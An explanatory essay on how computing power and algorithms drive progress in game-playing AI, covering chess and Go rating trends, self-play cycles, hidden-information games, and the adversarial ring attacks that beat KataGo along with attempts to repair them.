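| Period | 1957–2019 | from 1990 |
| Elo per tenfold increase in speed | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in rating that speed accounts for | 88% | 49% |

The slopes are very similar, but the Go line fits far less well. A typical Go program's rating was about 400 points above or below the line.

The regression's only explanatory variable is speed, so it can't show that hardware brought 88% of the progress in chess and 49% in Go. Computers got faster while programmers got better at writing chess programs. In the chess data, the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of speed, so a line based on speed also picks up much of what improved for other reasons over the same years. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the share attributed to computing power implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed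 to use it.

Go shows how closely better methods and more hardware can be linked. Until about 2006, Go programs had no good way to use a very large computer. Monte Carlo tree search gave them one, and in 2008 MoGo's developers ran it on supercomputers. When a new algorithm on a bigger machine raises a program's rating, the regression counts the gain as an effect of hardware.

The measure of computing power is also a poor match for self-play because it covers only speed, in positions per second for chess and arithmetic operations per second for Go, and leaves out training time. Two programs that play on identical computers get the same value even if one trained 50 times as long.

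Thompson and colleagues make a convincing case that speed causes strength, citing experiments by engineers and the large sums that owners paid for faster machines. The team behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, expected 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the fitted 242. But Thompson and colleagues also cite experiments showing that either better software or faster hardware alone would have brought a large gain. A modern chess program on an ordinary personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue reached it by examining 200 million positions per second, and old chess programs play much better on new computers.

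Over short periods, a good set of ideas can also do far more than new chips. The computing power of Go programs grew by about 95% a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase takes nearly six years, but the papers on ELF OpenGo and KataGo both first appeared in 2019. But such jumps are irregular, and each idea can be used only once. A program that already predicts ownership can't gain another factor of 1.65 by doing it again, whereas the owner of a cluster can always buy more of the same machines.

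### Computation for finding better methods

The developers had to train programs and compare them to learn that global pooling saved more computation than forced visits, and that mixed searches helped in Go but not in chess. More computing power makes such comparisons faster, so it also speeds up the search for better methods.

Wu's table required ten extra training runs of about two days each and nearly 150,000 test games. He couldn't afford longer runs, so the value of his techniques later in training remains uncertain. Sokota and colleagues tested three components of Ataraxos by removing one at a time and training each reduced version three times from different random weights. Nine runs as long as the main one would cost about $60,000 at most. At DeepNash's cost per run, nine runs would cost at least $27 million, and a university group could not have attempted them.

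A more efficient method reduces the computing power needed for the next round of experiments, which helps researchers find further improvements. With the 74 GPU-years that went into ELF OpenGo, someone could repeat KataGo's 19-day run about 50 times with different settings. The gain from a technique can be too small to detect in a single comparison, as Braun found when he tried stopping searches early. Halving the error of such a comparison takes about four times as many tests. These tests can run at the same time, unlike the updates within a training run, so four times as many machines can finish them in the same time.

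## What in a game resists more computation

How much a program learns from a million games depends partly on the game. The Hex experiments showed that a larger board raises the compute needed for perfect play, but other properties can waste compute less visibly. In some games, each result gives the program little information. In others, a program can train for a long time without improving, or without ever meeting the positions that would defeat it.

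### One result at the end of a long game

A single win or loss reveals little about any one move. Suppose a program has to choose between a move that wins 50% of the time and one that wins 51%. If it plays n games with each, chance produces a typical error of √(0.5/n) in the measured difference between the two win rates. The true difference is 0.01, and the program needs 20,000 games with each move to reduce the error to half of that. If the difference were ten times smaller, it would need 100 times as many games.

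Long games make such small differences common. If a game has ten times as many moves and they all matter about equally, each move changes the chance of winning by about a tenth as much, so judging a move takes 100 times as many game results. But each game also gives the program ten times as many moves to learn from. If the lessons from one move carry over to the others, the program needs only about ten times as many games. Each game takes ten times as long to play, so the total computation still rises about a hundredfold.

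The usual remedies are value predictions used in place of the result, KataGo's predictions of who will own each point, extra rewards, and the curriculum of short distances in Generals.io. Each gives the network something to learn from before the game ends. AlphaZero's search targets help too, but the search relies on the network's predictions of the result, which the network still has to learn from finished games.

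There is also a proven minimum. In 2020, Bai, Jin and Yu studied self-play in two-player zero-sum games and compared their methods with a lower bound that applies to every possible method. Apart from a factor that depends on the length of the game,

games needed ≥ constant × S(A + B)/ε²

S is the number of situations that can arise, A and B are the numbers of moves the two players can choose from in each situation, and ε is how much the best possible opponent may still gain against the learned strategy. The bound assumes that the learner knows the game only from playing it. A simple example shows where the bound comes from. In every situation of a game, one move wins slightly more often than the rest, by about ε. The learner can't tell in advance which move this is, so it has to try every move about 1/ε² times, for both players.

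With 1,000 situations, ten moves for each player and ε = 0.05, S(A + B)/ε² is 8 million. Halving ε raises it to 32 million. A faster computer plays these games sooner, and many computers can divide them up, but neither reduces the number of games needed. A better method can reduce it, but not below the bound. One of the methods that Bai and colleagues proposed comes close to the bound, while the best earlier method needed a number of games proportional to S² × A × B.

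The formula can't predict how many games Go requires. In practice, that number depends heavily on how well what is learned in one position applies to others. Go has far more positions than any computer could visit, yet after about 2.5 million games AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its network could apply what it learned to similar positions, whereas the games used to derive the bound have no such similarities. AlphaGo Zero also had the rules, so its search could work out some consequences of a move without playing a full game.

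### Learning in circles

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, but plain self-play can fail to learn it. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and each round of training finds the move that beats its latest version. It switches to paper, then to scissors, and in the third round returns to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before, but the program only repeats this cycle, and doubling the computer's speed would just make it do so twice as fast.

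Ratings can hide such a circle. If each version wins 75% of its games against the previous one, the Elo formula rates it 191 points higher. Ratings based only on games between neighbouring versions would then show a gain of about 5,700 points after thirty rounds, even if the last version was no better than the first.

An old remedy, fictitious play, trains a program against all its past play instead of only its latest version. Consider a rock-paper-scissors program that starts with rock, then always chooses the best answer to all its past moves, keeping its current move when there is a tie. It will play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. The program still cycles, but the share of each move approaches one third, and no opponent can gain an advantage against an even mixture. After 46 rounds, the best reply to its average play would gain 0.13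 points a game, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Halving that gain takes about four times as many rounds, so extra computation helps again, but with diminishing returns.

How much this matters depends on how common such circles are in real games. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that the strategies in most games people play for fun are arranged like a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width shows how many strategies at that skill level beat one another in circles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play either perfectly or as badly as possible.

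In the idealised version, the strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so circles can exist only within a layer. If a program trains against a population that includes an entire layer, any strategy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer. A population larger than the widest layer is therefore enough to keep training moving upwards, but nobody knows how wide the layers of a complicated game are.

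DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against a large and varied population of programs called a league. After learning from human games, its main agents played against themselves and past versions of the league's programs. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, which exposed weaknesses the main agents could then fix. League exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole. Only three of the twelve programs in training at any time were main agents, so most of the computation went into producing opponents for them.

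More recent results suggest that a league is often unnecessary. In a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, Rudolph and colleagues compared general learning rules such as PPO with specialised methods, including several built on fictitious play or growing populations. They measured exploitability, or how much the best possible opponent could gain. According to Straka and colleagues' summary, a general rule with a simple term to keep play varied did as well as the specialised methods or better, if it was carefully tuned. Some of the earlier failures of plain self-play may therefore have come from poor settings.

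The Generals.io agent supports this at a larger scale. It trained only against its current weights, with a small reward for keeping its choices varied, and led the human ladder for ten weeks. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers used human replays, extra rewards and a population of opponents, but reached only the top 25. The new agent also had a much faster simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the league. Ladder rank also measures success only against the strategies people tried, so an agent can rank high and still be very exploitable.

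### Hidden information

In Go, a move's value depends only on the position and what the players do afterwards. Sokota and colleagues explain that when players hold hidden information, a move's value also depends on what they would have done in situations that never arose.

A simplified hand of poker shows why. Two players each put one chip into the pot. The first player receives a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and can bet one more chip or give up the pot. The second sees the bet but not the hand, and can fold or call for one chip. Calling wins only if the hand is weak. The first player always bets with a strong hand and bluffs with a fraction b of weak ones.

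After a bet, the probability of a weak hand is b/(1 + b). Calling gains 3 chips against a weak hand and loses 1 against a strong one, so its average gain is

(3b − 1)/(1 + b)

The caller should therefore call if the bettor bluffs with more than a third of weak hands, and fold if the share is smaller. This is true even when the bettor has a strong hand, because the value of the call depends on how often the bettor would have bluffed with a weak one.

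The bettor faces a similar threshold. If the opponent calls a fraction c of bets, a bluff gains 2 − 3c chips on average, so bluffing is profitable only when c is below two thirds. In self-play, the two thresholds produce a cycle. If the caller calls too often, the bettor stops bluffing. Calling then loses chips, so the caller starts to fold, bluffing becomes profitable again, and the caller goes back to calling. The only point where neither side has a reason to change is b = 1/3 and c = 2/3.

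A small model shows how the size of the training updates affects this chase. Let x and y be the two players' distances from the point where neither wants to change. At each update, x changes by −ηy and y by +ηx, where η is the update size. This multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards, and faster hardware only gets them further from good play. Now add a pull of strength α, which shrinks both distances by a fraction ηα at each update. The multiplier becomes

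(1 − ηα)² + η²

The players move closer to equilibrium only if the update size η is less than 2α/(1 + α²), which is about 2α when α is small. With α = 0.1, each update of size 0.1 brings them about 0.5% closer, but each update of size 0.3 moves them about 1.5% further away.

This is why Sokota and colleagues shrink Ataraxos's updates as they weaken its pull towards random play. In the model, with η equal to α, halving both makes the players approach the resting point at a quarter of the speed. Because the updates run one after another, running more machines in parallel can't remove this slowdown. Real training is noisier and far more complicated than this two-number model, but the model shows why stability and speed compete.

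Hidden information can also make planning require an infeasible amount of computation. The most successful earlier methods for poker transform the game, and the computation this takes grows with the number of hands a player could hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, too many for faster chips to make this approach feasible.

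In games with hidden information, good play also involves deliberate randomness, so weaker players beat top players more often than in chess. It therefore takes more games to measure whether a new version has improved.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go has no hidden information, and by 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs solely to beat it. Each attacker learned from its own moves in games against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to the network but could not see the weights.

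An untrained attacker would have lost every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won more often. It could learn even from losses because it used KataGo's extra training targets, such as the ownership of each point.

The first successful attacker got KataGo, which was playing without search, to end the game by passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

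A new attacker, trained against this defence, found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's visits doubled roughly eleven times between these tests, while the attacker's lead shrank from about 620 Elo points to about 160. That is around 40 points per doubling, whereas the KataGo project expects 150 to 250 from doubling a program's speed. The comparison is rough, since search usually helps less at such depths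 and 50 games is a small sample.

The attacker loses to most amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs, so the three form a circle like rock, paper and scissors. In the idealised spinning top, all three would have to belong to the same layer. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that games like Go contain fewer circles as skill rises, and Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against relying on that pattern for a program like KataGo.

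People can use the same strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days on V100s. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later estimated it at 10%. Although this was a small fraction of the computation used in KataGo's years of training, it was more than four times what the original KataGo had needed to overtake ELF OpenGo. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the work, one of the researchers recalls that the team considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle GPUs,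 and a few days later the attacker suddenly began to win.

### Why rings confuse the network

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave a likely explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network has to count its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points, so a natural way for the network to count is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but if the group forms a ring, the totals can travel all the way round and the network may count the same liberties two or three times.

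Wu found that editing the position to break the ring consistently removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group stays surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right. Small rings cause no trouble, because they are common and a few layers can take in the whole shape. Large rings in danger of capture probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a method of counting that fails on them still works almost all the time.

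Other programs have the same weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the attacker had memorised KataGo's habits. When Wu tested ring positions by hand, both programs' networks misjudged them as badly as KataGo's did.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits per move.

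Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo versions and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program from scratch with a transformer, in case the weakness came from how KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points on the board. The table gives the attacker's training compute as a percentage of its target's.

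| Target | Attacker | Target's visits per move | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
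| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Every defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on but lost to a newly trained attacker. The new ring attacks differed from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, since an amateur can defend against all of the ring attacks by capturing the inner group first.

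The defences made attacks harder. The original attack had won 97% of games when its target used 4,096 visits. The separately trained attacker won only 4% at that setting, even after 1,401 GPU-days, though it won 81% when its target used 512 visits.

After the nine rounds, the final defended version of KataGo still beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds it had trained against, but it couldn't apply what it had learned to slightly different rings. One commenter on *Go has been un-solved* had instead predicted a cycle in which KataGo would learn to defend against rings in one corner, then forget this when the attacks moved to another.

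In the "gift" attack, which exploits a different weakness, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board forbids the recapture. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, Wu notes that this rule doesn't change the right move in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape is usually harmless, and the network's predictions for it didn't change when he changed the rule. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so deeper search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

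The transformer result counts against the idea that KataGo's type of network is the main cause. The attack used far more computation than the transformer's training, but only because that training was short, at 563 GPU-days. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

A design that combines both kinds of layer did better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that it lowered the original attack's chance of success from about 70% to 24% across 24 recorded games. But the test used fixed positions from games against KataGo, and KataGo's own repaired versions also did well against old attacks until someone trained a new one. KataGo's recent move to transformers may therefore not remove the weakness.

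### Would more self-play have found it?

KataGo may simply have needed more games. An attack trained against an early version worked poorly against later ones, so ordinary self-play had already changed its weaknesses. Once large rings appeared in a few tenths of a percent of games, Wu saw the network's evaluations of many of them change dramatically within two months. This suggests that the network could learn about rings but had lacked examples. There is also a theoretical argument for more games, since idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

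The other reading is that plain self-play keeps such positions rare however long it runs. Both sides use the same network, so if it fails to evaluate a ring as capturable, neither side has a reason to aim for one. Doubling the number of games doubles the number of rings but leaves their share of the training data unchanged, so the network still gains more from improving at ordinary positions. By 2022, KataGo had received 30 to 40 times the training compute of Wu's original run and still had the weakness. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, because an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

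The readings differ mainly about how long "enough" self-play would take, and the evidence suggests a very long time. If, for example, one ordinary game in 100,000 contained an instructive ring, starting 0.08% of games from ring positions would supply 80 times as many examples, and ordinary self-play would need about 80 times the computation to match it. Even the larger supply has not been enough. Rings vary in size, the state of the groups inside and outside them, and the number of liberties on each side. Wu thinks experience with ordinary fights carries over poorly to this huge range of cases.

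Computation seems to help more when it is used to search for weaknesses, as AlphaStar's exploiters did during training. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, and Tseng and colleagues say the bottleneck is how quickly new attacks can be found. They propose faster attack methods and a larger, more varied set of attackers. Attackers can train in parallel on separate machines, so a larger cluster could search for many weaknesses at once.
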